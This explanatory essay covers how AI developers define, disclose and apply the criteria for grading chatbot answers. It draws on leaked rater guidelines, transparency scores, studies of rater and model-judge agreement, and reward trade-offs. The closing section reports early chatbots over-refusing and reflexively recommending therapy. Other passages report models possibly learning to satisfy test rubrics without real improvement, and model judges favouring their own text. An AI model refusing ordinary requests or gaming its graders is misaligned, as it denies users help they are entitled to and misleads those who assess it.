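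The levels of authority give more guidance, because they determine which instruction takes priority when a developer and a user disagree. But much grading involves no such disagreement. If a user asks a plain question and gets one clear answer with a small error and one accurate but confusing answer, a ranking of instructions can't be used to decide which is better. OpenAI's 2022 evaluation instructions gave raters a rule for such cases.

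Rewards can also produce behaviour that no policy mentions. OpenAI explains that the Spec used to advise models to show their work before answering hard problems that required calculation, and that its newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning anyway. This habit is useful and OpenAI noticed it, but the same process could teach a habit that nobody wanted and that the policy doesn't mention.

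Published policies are still useful to outsiders because, as OpenAI argues, a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". A user who gets a lecture about tobacco can point to the example and show that OpenAI didn't intend it. But the user can't find out whether the graders missed the lecture, penalised it too lightly, or never saw a similar prompt. OpenAI lists several reasons why its models depart from the Spec, and each would need a different fix. For example, training can lag behind the text, accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, or generalise badly to new situations.

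### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Google also publishes guidelines on the kinds of output its Gemini app should avoid. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026. In 2025, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions that the chatbot receives before a conversation. System prompts steer a model that has already been trained, so they reveal little about how the company graded answers during training.

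DeepSeek's V4 report discloses that the company trains with rubric-guided data, but that alone does not show what the rubrics contain.

The best source for comparing companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

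The researchers placed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba in a middle group, along with Amazon. That group averaged 36.

| Company | Model assessed | Result in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Who prepared the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | Middle group | −14 | The company |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Middle group | −5 | The Index team |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Middle group | −6 | The company |
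| Meta | Llama 4 | Middle group | −29 | The company |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | Not scored in 2024 | The Index team |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | Not scored in 2024 | The Index team |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | Not scored in 2024 | The Index team |

The average fell by 17 points from 2024, partly because the scoring changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators and that it made several of them harder to meet. Companies also cooperated less, with only 30% of those the team contacted agreeing to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before. But some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

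DeepSeek and Alibaba scored poorly even though anyone can download their models. Such models are called "open-weight", but the weights are the numbers inside the trained network, not the importance given to each grading criterion. Someone who downloads DeepSeek-R1 can run it and study its answers without learning what reward DeepSeek used to train it.

Only one of the 100 indicators directly covers instructions for the people who create training data. To meet it, a company should disclose the instructions it gives for each of its five largest sources of new human-generated data. This indicator, "Instructions for data generation", belongs to a group of 12 on how companies acquire data, where companies tend to score poorly. It counts for as much as naming the provider of the computers used for training. A company could keep every rater guideline secret and still score 99, so the total score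 is a poor measure of how much a company discloses about grading.

The Index gives companies separate credit for disclosing which model behaviours they permit, restrict and prohibit. A company can therefore earn a point for its behaviour policy but none for its instructions to data workers.

None of the indicators specifically covers the rubrics that model judges use or the weights on different rewards. The closest, "Model objectives", requires a clear description of what each training stage is meant to achieve. This gap will matter more as models do more of the grading. Several companies reported to the Index in 2024 that they used no human labour to create training data. Such companies have no rater guidelines to publish but may have thousands of rubrics.

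AI companies seem to be more open with business customers than with consumers. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest on data, computing and other inputs. This may be partly because businesses can ask questions before they sign a contract, but Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency.

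### Open preference data

Preference data would show outsiders which answers raters chose, even where the instructions remain private. Very little of it is available for the models people use. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data "released with the methods used to collect it".

Open human preference datasets exist, and Lambert names Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference as the largest recent ones released for models. But no model has fully public human preference data and collection methods, which would let a researcher trace a criterion from the instructions through the raters' choices to the model's behaviour.

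Contracts are one obstacle to disclosure. Lambert notes that data vendors' default terms often prohibit the buyer from releasing the data. A lab that wanted to publish it would have to negotiate permission in advance. The labeling instructions should be easier to release, since they are written before any data is collected, but Lambert's main example of published instructions is still the set OpenAI released for InstructGPT.

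Open datasets from other projects are an imperfect substitute for a company's own data. Preference data works best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, because each model family tends to answer in its own way. Under the same guidelines, raters might prefer the shorter answer when one model's answers are too long and the longer answer when another's are too short. A public dataset collected from one model can therefore mislead readers about what raters rewarded in another.

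Some preference data has no written criteria. Chatbots often let users mark an answer with a thumbs up or down, or show two answers and ask which is better. Lambert explains that companies may use these choices to train future models or only to compare existing ones, depending on the application. Users apply whatever standards they like, so there is no rubric to publish. A company could still disclose whether it trains on the choices and how much weight it gives them relative to other rewards.

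### Public rubrics for evaluation

Companies are more willing to publish the rubrics they use to test finished models. For example, OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A model judge checks which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

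HealthBench gives outsiders both the wording and the weights of its criteria, which they lack for the criteria used in training. Suppose one conversation has three criteria. An answer gets 10 points for telling the user to seek emergency care and 5 for explaining the warning signs, but loses 8 for recommending an unsafe dose. An answer that meets all three criteria gets 7 of a possible 15 points, or about 0.47. Anyone who reads this rubric can see that the unsafe dose loses fewer points than the emergency advice gains, and can object to that weighting.

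OpenAI also released Model Spec Evals in March 2026, a small set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. OpenAI uses it to find where its models depart from the Spec and to check whether they interpret the text as intended. The company reports broad improvement over time and attributes a small part of the difference to judging older models by newer policies.

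Neither release reveals how OpenAI grades answers in training. Developers have good reason to keep test scores separate from the rewards that change a model. A model trained on the test's own criteria could learn to satisfy them without giving better medical advice, and the test would then no longer measure the quality of that advice. Training may also use different criteria for the same subject, or combine a health score with rewards for tone, safety and brevity that HealthBench leaves out.

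OpenAI might still train on rubrics that closely resemble HealthBench's, which wouldn't be surprising. But Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests whose results it reports, so outsiders can't tell how closely a public test matches the private grading.

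## What do leaked rater guidelines show?

Journalists, rather than AI companies, have revealed most of what outsiders know about recent rater guidelines. Between 2023 and 2026, they obtained instructions for work on the chatbots of OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Google and Microsoft. These documents specify how to handle cases that the companies' public policies leave unresolved. Meta's also contained rules that the company would not defend once they became public.

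### Project Lily

Joseph Cox, a journalist at the technology news site 404 Media, reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and grade possible replies. Cox saw instruction guides, Slack channels, real user prompts and the rating system for the project, which is codenamed Lily.

A Lily reviewer reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of answers. Secondary reports describe four answers per prompt, scores from 1 to 7 and at least three highlighted passages. InstructGPT's raters also had to consider what the user meant to ask, but Lily's reviewers have to write it down before grading.

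Reviewers see a summary of the user's past ChatGPT activity above some prompts, and it occasionally includes where the user lives. This is a privacy problem. The location also affects the grading, since the best answer to a question about tenancy rights, for example, depends on the country.

According to one guide, answers should show an understanding of the user's intent, be helpful and accurate, and have a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". More specific rules appear in Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which summarises 404 Media's reporting. Reviewers check for condescension, sycophancy, emojis and too much "AI-speak". ChatGPT may write "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like".

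Anthropic and DeepMind already had versions of the rule against an AI claiming human experiences it hasn't had in 2022. The rule is harder to apply to "I know what that's like", because people say it to be kind. A reviewer grading a reply to someone whose father has just died has to reward warmth while penalising one of the most common ways of expressing it. One reviewer complained that the rules kept changing and often clashed.

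It is unclear how much accuracy counts. Under the guide, answers should be accurate, but Tech Times UK reports that Lily's reviewers flag only obvious mistakes, which suggests that other teams check facts. If so, a polished answer with a subtle error could score well in Lily, and only the fact-checkers would mark it down.

A week later, Cox (2026) described further documents in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Some OpenAI projects involve more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom only review the work of others. These reviewers are instructed to look for raters who use AI, which can get a rater fired, but not to tell raters how they were detected, because that would make AI use easier to hide. So the raters don't see all of the criteria used to judge them.

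### Style in private and in public

OpenAI based its public policy partly on private instructions like these. According to its *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), the first draft of the Model Spec, parts of the text came from documentation the company had already used for RLHF.

The public and private texts agree on style. The 2025 versions of the Spec opposed sycophancy and condescension and asked for clear, direct writing, and Lily's reviewers penalise the same faults. The private rules are more specific. A reviewer with a list of banned phrases has less to guess than a reader of the Spec, who knows that OpenAI doesn't want flattery but not whether opening with "Great question!" counts.

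OpenAI cut most of the Spec's style guidance six weeks after Cox's first report, but there is no evidence that the report prompted the cut. Lily makes it more likely that OpenAI kept fixed style standards elsewhere. In September 2026, OpenAI had private standards specific enough to rule out a single phrase. Unless OpenAI has since dropped them, a contractor on the project knows much more about how ChatGPT is supposed to write than someone who has read the whole public Spec.

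### Borderline cases

The most consequential leak was a Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Reuters reported in August 2025 that it was more than 200 pages long and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable chatbot behaviour when building and training Meta's AI products. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it.

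The document explained its rules mostly through examples. It allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to describe a child as attractive, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. An exception to the ban on hate speech allowed the chatbot to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. A chatbot could also write a false story about a living public figure if it added a note saying the story was untrue.

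It's hard to imagine Meta publishing a principle that permits chatbots to flirt with children. The leaked guidelines reveal that permission because someone had to sort example sentences into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A short public statement that chatbots must not sexualise children would have been compatible with several ways of sorting those examples, including this one.

The standards also stated that acceptable answers were not necessarily ideal or even preferable. They therefore resembled LaMDA's safety filter, which excluded unsafe answers but didn't rank the rest. If raters then preferred whichever acceptable answer was most engaging, a romantic reply to a child could have earned a high reward. No public evidence shows whether that happened.

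Google's raters have had to apply a similarly fine distinction. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that, under guidelines revised earlier that year, Gemini could repeat a racial slur that the user had typed but could not introduce one itself. This is defensible, since someone might want a hateful message translated or ask what a word means. But users can't tell from a public ban on hate speech whether repetition counts, and raters need to know before they can grade.

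Data vendors write such rules too. Futurism reports that the magazine Inc. uncovered safety guidelines from Surge AI, a data-labelling company. They cover subjects including medical advice, sexually explicit content, hate speech and violence. Surge's subsidiary DataAnnotation.Tech hires contractors who help train models such as Anthropic's Claude. If vendors' rules also affect the ratings, an AI company could publish all its own guidelines and still leave out some of the instructions its raters received.

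### Political choices

In February 2025, Business Insider reported on documents for xAI's "tutors", as the company calls its raters. In the documents, xAI asked tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in Grok's answers. It also listed subjects that Grok should avoid unless a user raised them, including political activism and what it called "social phobias", such as racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism. Some tutors told Business Insider that the training seemed to favour right-wing views.

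Elon Musk, who founded xAI, had said publicly that he wanted Grok to be closer to politically neutral. Raters need some idea of what bias looks like to grade neutrality, and whoever supplies that idea makes a political choice. A list that names only left-wing faults will lead even a rater with no political opinions to catch more left-wing slant than right-wing slant, and the reverse is true of a list that names only right-wing faults.

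This is probably the best example of a rule that affects many users but that they couldn't infer from a company's stated aims. Two companies could both promise neutrality, give their raters opposite lists, and each believe it had kept its promise.

### Time limits and tie-breakers

Bloomberg reported in July 2023 that some contractors working on Bard, the Google chatbot that preceded Gemini, had as little as three minutes to review an answer. At 250 words a minute, a rater comparing two 300-word answers would need about 2.4 minutes to read them, leaving about 36 seconds to check the facts and choose. A rater on that schedule would mostly be grading whether an answer looked accurate, however carefully Google had defined accuracy.

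Under the guidelines that Bloomberg saw, raters judging helpfulness didn't need to do a rigorous fact check and could rely on what they knew or on a quick web search. In one example, Bard's answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" gave the wrong release year for his film *Moonwalker*. The guidelines treated this error as minor because the year mattered little to the question. That seems sensible, but it is more lenient than Nvidia's correctness scale in *HelpSteer2*.

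An employee of Appen, one of the firms that supplied Google's raters, wrote to the US Congress in May 2023 that the pace of work would make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". An excerpt from the Guardian's 2025 report, reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, includes a similar concern from a Gemini rater, who came to doubt the quality of her own work as the constraints tightened. Another rater, who had worked on five projects for the contractor GlobalLogic, said she saw a prompt and two answers, chose the answer that best fitted the guidelines, and rated it according to any violations.

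Google's rules also covered prompts that raters didn't understand. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that GlobalLogic's raters had been free to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, in coding or mathematics for instance, but that new instructions told them not to. They were to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked the relevant knowledge. This meant answers could be rated by people less able to tell whether they were correct, even if the criterion for correctness stayed the same. The change may have done little harm if Google used the notes to discount those ratings for accuracy and kept them for style.

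Microsoft's instructions for Copilot's image editor rely on speed deliberately. According to Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Users' Prompts and Uploaded Images Are Reviewed by Human Contractors* (2026), which summarises a 404 Media report from September 2026, a contractor sees a user's request, the uploaded picture and two edited versions, and picks the better edit. The criteria are:

- whether the edit follows the user's instructions
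- whether it preserves the parts of the image that should stay the same
- whether it has visible flaws
- its overall quality.

One set of instructions then advises contractors to "trust your intuition" and ask themselves which edit immediately feels better at a glance. This helps when two edits are equally faithful to the request. But if the more attractive edit has also subtly changed a person's face, the second criterion favours the other edit. A contractor relying on intuition could easily miss the change and might prefer the more attractive edit.

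None of the four criteria concerns whether Copilot should have made the edit. Contractors reported requests to shorten a woman's skirt or enlarge her breasts. One contractor asked for a way to flag unsafe content in the task, and one contractor wondered who had decided that Copilot should now focus on "basically generating porn". Bot Mutiny notes that Microsoft employs these contractors to judge quality, not to vet offensive material. Another system may block or penalise such edits, but under these criteria alone, the more convincing edit scores higher whatever the user asked for. Leaving out a criterion is also a product decision, and a public list of prohibited uses wouldn't show that these raters had no way to apply those prohibitions.

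### What companies changed

Meta is the only company known to have rewritten its rules because of a leak. It confirmed that the leaked document was genuine and removed the passages on romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called those passages erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, which is hard to reconcile with their approval by several departments. Meta did not revise other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to release the new version.

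Later that month, after a US senator opened an investigation, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or talk to them about self-harm. In September 2025, Business Insider obtained newer guidelines for Meta's contractors that banned romantic role-play involving minors, so the new rule's wording, like the old one's, became public through a leak.

OpenAI's response to the Lily report was about privacy. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users that humans may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer at first, but pointed to a help page after publication. It said that it filters out personal information before contractors see a conversation, but acknowledges that the filter makes mistakes. Microsoft replied that it uses customer data as its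 terms of use describe. Neither company addressed the rating criteria, perhaps because the reporting was mostly about who reads the chats, not how they grade the replies.

Google responded to Bloomberg's report by saying that its suppliers employ the raters and set their working conditions. There is no public sign that it revised its time limits or the rule on skipping prompts. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, but it did so in response to an unauthorised change that had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. It did not publish the tutors' instructions.

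Exposure can also make companies more secretive. In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI, which supplied raters to Google, Meta and xAI, had kept thousands of pages of project material in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some were manuals for improving Bard that Google had marked confidential. Scale AI then opened an investigation and disabled public sharing of its documents. This was reasonable security, since some of the files also contained contractors' personal details, but it removed an accidental source of information without providing an official one.

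Meta's case suggests that exposing a document creates the most public pressure when the document contains a specific rule that almost nobody would defend. Building pressure over a three-minute time limit or an instruction to trust one's intuition is much harder, even though these may affect far more ratings.

### What the leaks leave out

Reporters publish the most newsworthy parts of a leak, so a few alarming examples from a 200-page document don't show what the rest of it was like. Sometimes reporters also have to withhold the most useful material. Cox saw real prompts from Project Lily but quoted none of them, to protect his sources. Worked examples with their grades would have shown how reviewers handle a conflict between warmth and honesty, which the general instructions can't show.

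Many leaked documents have no clear date. Surge AI's guidelines, last updated in July 2024, are an exception, but even a document with a clear date may have been replaced by the time the public reads it. If Lily's rules change as often as the reviewer claimed, the reported version could already be out of date.

A document may also cover only one project. Lily is separate from the teams that look for users who may harm themselves or others, and under its guide, reviewers are supposed to escalate conversations with potential safety concerns. Someone who saw only the style rules or only the safety team's instructions might misjudge how much OpenAI cares about style relative to safety. Readers could misinterpret Microsoft's image criteria in the same way.

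The biggest gap in the leaked guidelines is that they don't show what happens to a rating after the rater submits it. Google told TechCrunch and the Guardian that its raters' scores do not directly affect its algorithms, and that it combines them with other data to measure how well its systems work. If so, some of the leaked Google guidelines describe how it tests its models, not how it trains them. The distinction matters because a company may set different priorities for each, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. But it is less sharp than Google's wording implies, because raters still influence what users get if a company uses test scores to decide which version of a model to release.

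OpenAI could use Lily's ratings to train a reward model, to check the grades of a model judge, or to compare two versions of ChatGPT before release. Until OpenAI says which it does, outsiders can't tell whether the rule against saying "I know what that's like" changed how ChatGPT talks to people or only lowered its score on a test.

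## How closely do ratings follow the written criteria?

Raters who have read the same instructions often choose different answers. Ouyang and colleagues report that the raters whose choices trained InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers compared their own choices with their raters' and found only about 63% agreement. A company that published its rubric would therefore disclose the criteria it gave its raters, but the ratings may not follow those criteria closely.

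### What an agreement rate measures

Two people choosing at random would agree on half of all comparisons. Agreement of 72.6% is a little under halfway from there to perfect agreement, and 63% is about a quarter of the way.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI compared raters with other raters and Anthropic compared raters with researchers. OpenAI had also screened its raters and given them detailed definitions, while Anthropic largely relied on its raters' intuition. The screening doesn't seem to explain OpenAI's higher figure, since a second group of OpenAI raters, who had not taken the screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. In an earlier project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so many comparisons are close calls even for the researchers.

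Suppose that the rubric supports exactly one answer in each comparison, and that each rater independently finds it with probability *p*. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

```
agreement = p^2 + (1 - p)^2
```

An agreement rate of 72.6% then implies that each rater is right about 84% of the time. But raters could reach the same rate through a shared habit unrelated to the rubric, such as preferring longer answers. They could also disagree while both following the rubric, if it doesn't settle the case. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) points out that a rater has to interpret the user's request, work out which principles apply, and decide which takes priority if they conflict. An agreement rate doesn't show at which of these steps two raters diverged.

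In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues compared raters' choices with 21 written principles from an earlier project. They used GPT-4o to judge which of two answers each principle favoured, if either. The principles conflicted on 15–20% of pairs, and on the rest they favoured the same answer or neither. Where at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, human raters chose the other answer 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's 2022 harmlessness data and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF, another public dataset.

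These figures suggest that someone with a sensible list of principles would often mispredict the ratings, even when the list seems clear. They don't measure how often raters disobeyed the 21 principles, which the raters had never seen, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs.

### When raters disagree with themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some ratings don't express a preference. They looked for people who had scored the same or very similar material more than once, and counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

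One dataset used by Ghafouri and colleagues, PRISM, contains people's scores for chatbot answers. One rater gave the same reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical exchange inconsistently. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning that the rater probably had no real view, and 14 as preferences the rater had formed on the spot. In one of those 14, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A clearer rubric could help with that case by telling raters whether to reward neutrality, but it probably couldn't give them a stable opinion of a greeting.

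The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. Across three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 29% of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

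They claim that removing the most inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. To test this, they repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote, first from all the raters and then from only the more consistent or the less consistent half. According to their appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts changed when they used only the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they used only the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure seems to add these two counts together, which make almost 19% of the prompts. Removing the inconsistent raters accounts for only the 17 changes, or about 11%.

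Even 11% is a lot for a change that leaves the instructions untouched, but there are two reasons to expect a lower figure in ordinary training data. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, where a few votes can change the result. They also gave participants only two example scores, one for a question about the weather and one for a request about trafficking children, and asked them to use their own values to score anything in between. A company's rubric would normally offer more guidance.

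The voting test also measured inconsistency differently, by how much a person's scores varied within a topic relative to their scores in general. Prompts on the same topic could range from mild to severe, so a careful rater who distinguished between them might look inconsistent, while someone who condemned the whole topic would look consistent. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters scored harm 13 points higher on average.

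### Experts with a detailed rubric

Better-qualified raters and more detailed instructions don't always solve the problem. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 answers to invented messages about mental health, 90 each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The psychiatrists scored eight factors, including correctness, empathy and potential harm, on five-point scales with detailed descriptions. They spent 90 minutes practising and discussing discrepancies before rating the answers independently.

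The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters. It ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" to 0.295 for active listening. By convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. This measure also falls when the answers are similar in quality, so the values may be low partly because four capable models wrote comparable replies. In absolute terms, the psychiatrists' scores typically deviated by about half a point.

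The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about answers concerning ADHD. Their differences were systematic. When rating boundaries, one psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers. When a colleague gave an answer a 4, this psychiatrist gave it a 2 in 163 of 170 cases.

Interviews revealed why. The stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to be providing therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's view.

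Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would help, because the psychiatrists hold different clinical philosophies. This seems too pessimistic for disclaimers. A company could add one sentence to the rubric saying whether raters should require an explicit reminder, and the scores would probably converge. But the psychiatrists would then be applying the company's judgment rather than their own, which defeats part of the purpose of hiring psychiatrists. It is much harder to imagine a sentence that would settle how directive a chatbot should be with someone who is suicidal.

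The study is small. All three psychiatrists trained in the United States, and each rated every answer only once, so we can't tell how consistent each psychiatrist's ratings would be. Jafari and colleagues present the study as proof that psychiatrists can disagree with each other in this way, not as an estimate of how often they do.

### Time, training and shortcuts

Raters also need enough time and knowledge to apply a rubric. Google's contractors sometimes had three minutes per answer, and later lost the option of skipping prompts outside their expertise. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* suggests that such problems are widespread. It reports a survey of 160 US data workers that the union conducted with the advocacy group TechEquity. More than half of those who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the work accurately, and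 87% of all respondents regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The survey includes people who rate search results, and dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to answer it, so these figures aren't reliable estimates for chatbot raters.

Some raters get a chatbot to do the work, and several contractors on OpenAI projects have lost their jobs for it. One contractor told Cox that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. They are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable.

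Most of these clues appear in written feedback, so a rater who took only a choice between two answers from a chatbot would be harder to catch. The resulting data would look like human preferences, but would reflect an unknown model's interpretation of the rubric, or choices made without the rubric if the rater hadn't included it.

Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. A few such raters would do limited damage where the better answer is obvious. If 80% of conscientious raters prefer answer A and a tenth of the workforce always picks B, A still gets 72% of the votes. But if only 52% of conscientious raters prefer A, its share drops to 47% and B wins.

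Errors that many raters share are harder to remove. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that sustained stress could change what raters reward, and that shared working conditions could push many of them in the same direction. Suppose 60% of rested raters prefer answer A but only 45% of strained raters do. If strained raters supply two thirds of the ratings, the data will show a tie, and collecting more ratings under the same conditions will not change that.

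Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and set out five predictions, some of which can only be tested with companies' private data. They also describe an audit that would look for signs such as unusually intense emotional validation in models' answers. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and that there is much less on raters who compare answers.

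### Are model judges more faithful?

Model judges don't get tired or bored, and they give highly repeatable verdicts on narrow questions. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, had Claude Opus 4.5 grade the same 30 answers five times. The model gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 rubric items. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests how well agents design software specifications, two human reviewers agreed on 89.6% of criteria. A single model judgment agreed with a human reviewer 89.9% of the time on average, so by this measure the model could substitute for either reviewer as well as the other could.

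Both benchmarks use specific criteria that a judge can mark as met or not met. *SWE Atlas* attributes the strong agreement between its three judge models to items that each cover a single point and make sense on their own.

Broader criteria are less reliable. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on three datasets that people had already rated. It measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The judges reached 0.58 when scoring news summaries and 0.38 when deciding whether health answers met criteria from HealthBench. Some judges' scores also varied between runs. On the summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nearly identical scores each time, while GPT-6 Luna's run-to-run disagreement was 0.246.

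Han and Kim then tried to repair the rubrics by having a model clarify the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. As a control, they had it rewrite the same number of other clauses. On the news summaries, clarifying the disputed clauses raised alpha by 0.069, while the control edits barely changed it. But the judges agreed no more closely with the human experts. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard the researchers had set in advance.

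A clearer rubric can therefore make judges agree on an interpretation that people don't share. The model that rewrote the clauses wasn't given the human ratings, so when a phrase had two possible meanings, it could easily have picked the one the human raters hadn't used. A company that reported only how well its judges agreed with each other would miss this mismatch.

Judges also have preferences that are not in any rubric. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises evidence that the order of two answers can affect the verdict and that judges favour text they wrote themselves, possibly because it is familiar. It also cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures repeatability separately from agreement with people.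 In that study, two small models scored every answer three times under one rubric.

Model judges probably apply narrow criteria at least as consistently as people do. There is only a weak case that they follow broad criteria, such as helpfulness, more faithfully than people do, partly because researchers usually measure faithfulness by comparing judges with human raters, who don't follow rubrics perfectly either. If a company uses a single judge, that judge's mistakes affect every answer it grades, whereas the mistakes of a varied group of people partly cancel out.

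### What a reader of a rubric would also need

The most useful addition to a published rubric would be figures for how closely raters agreed on each criterion. In the psychiatrists' study, a reader who saw only the pooled figure of 0.269 would not know that agreement on boundaries was much lower. Jafari and colleagues note that most major papers on RLHF don't report agreement in their methods sections.

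Companies could also report how often raters give the same rating when they see an item again. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add about $250 to a $5,000 rating job. If the judge is a model, companies could instead report its name, version and settings, the results of repeated runs, and how its ratings compare with people's.

Readers would also need to know who the raters were, but they would learn little from a demographic breakdown alone. Li and colleagues found that personal traits explained about 2% of the variation in harm scores, or 7% when they allowed for combinations of traits, while features of the prompts explained 27%. The raters' training, expertise and time per task may be more informative. For experts, Jafari and colleagues recommend recording each person's clinical approach before the rating starts, so that readers can tell whether a score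 of 2 came from someone who requires an explicit disclaimer.

Finally, a company would have to explain how it combines scores when raters disagree. Suppose three experts give answer X scores of 4, 4 and 2, and all give answer Y a 3. If the company averages the scores, X wins by 3.3 to 3. If it counts only the lowest score, which might be sensible for answers about suicide, Y wins by 3 to 2.

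## How does the choice of criteria change a model's behaviour?

Changing the criteria, or the rule for combining them, can make the same model refuse more or less often, use a different tone and answer questions it would otherwise avoid. Experiments show this clearly for large changes, such as training on harmlessness alone or replacing a whole list of principles. There is much less evidence for small changes, such as rewording one line of a rubric.

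### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Anthropic collected separate ratings for helpfulness and harmfulness in 2022, which let it vary the balance between them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reward models trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Every mixture had about 42,000 comparisons, so only the proportions changed.

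A reward model trained only on usefulness or only on harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other criterion. This is probably because the most useful answer to a request for help with a bank robbery, for example, is also the most harmful, so a reward model trained only on usefulness reliably scores it highest.

When the researchers made harmlessness errors count ten times as much in training, larger reward models lost less accuracy on helpfulness. Accuracy fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. The trade-off may therefore be milder in today's models, though this test measured how well reward models predict raters' choices, not how chatbots behave.

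Early in the project, many of the chatbots gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. A model can get a very good harmlessness score by replying "I can't answer that", which is easier to learn than giving useful advice.

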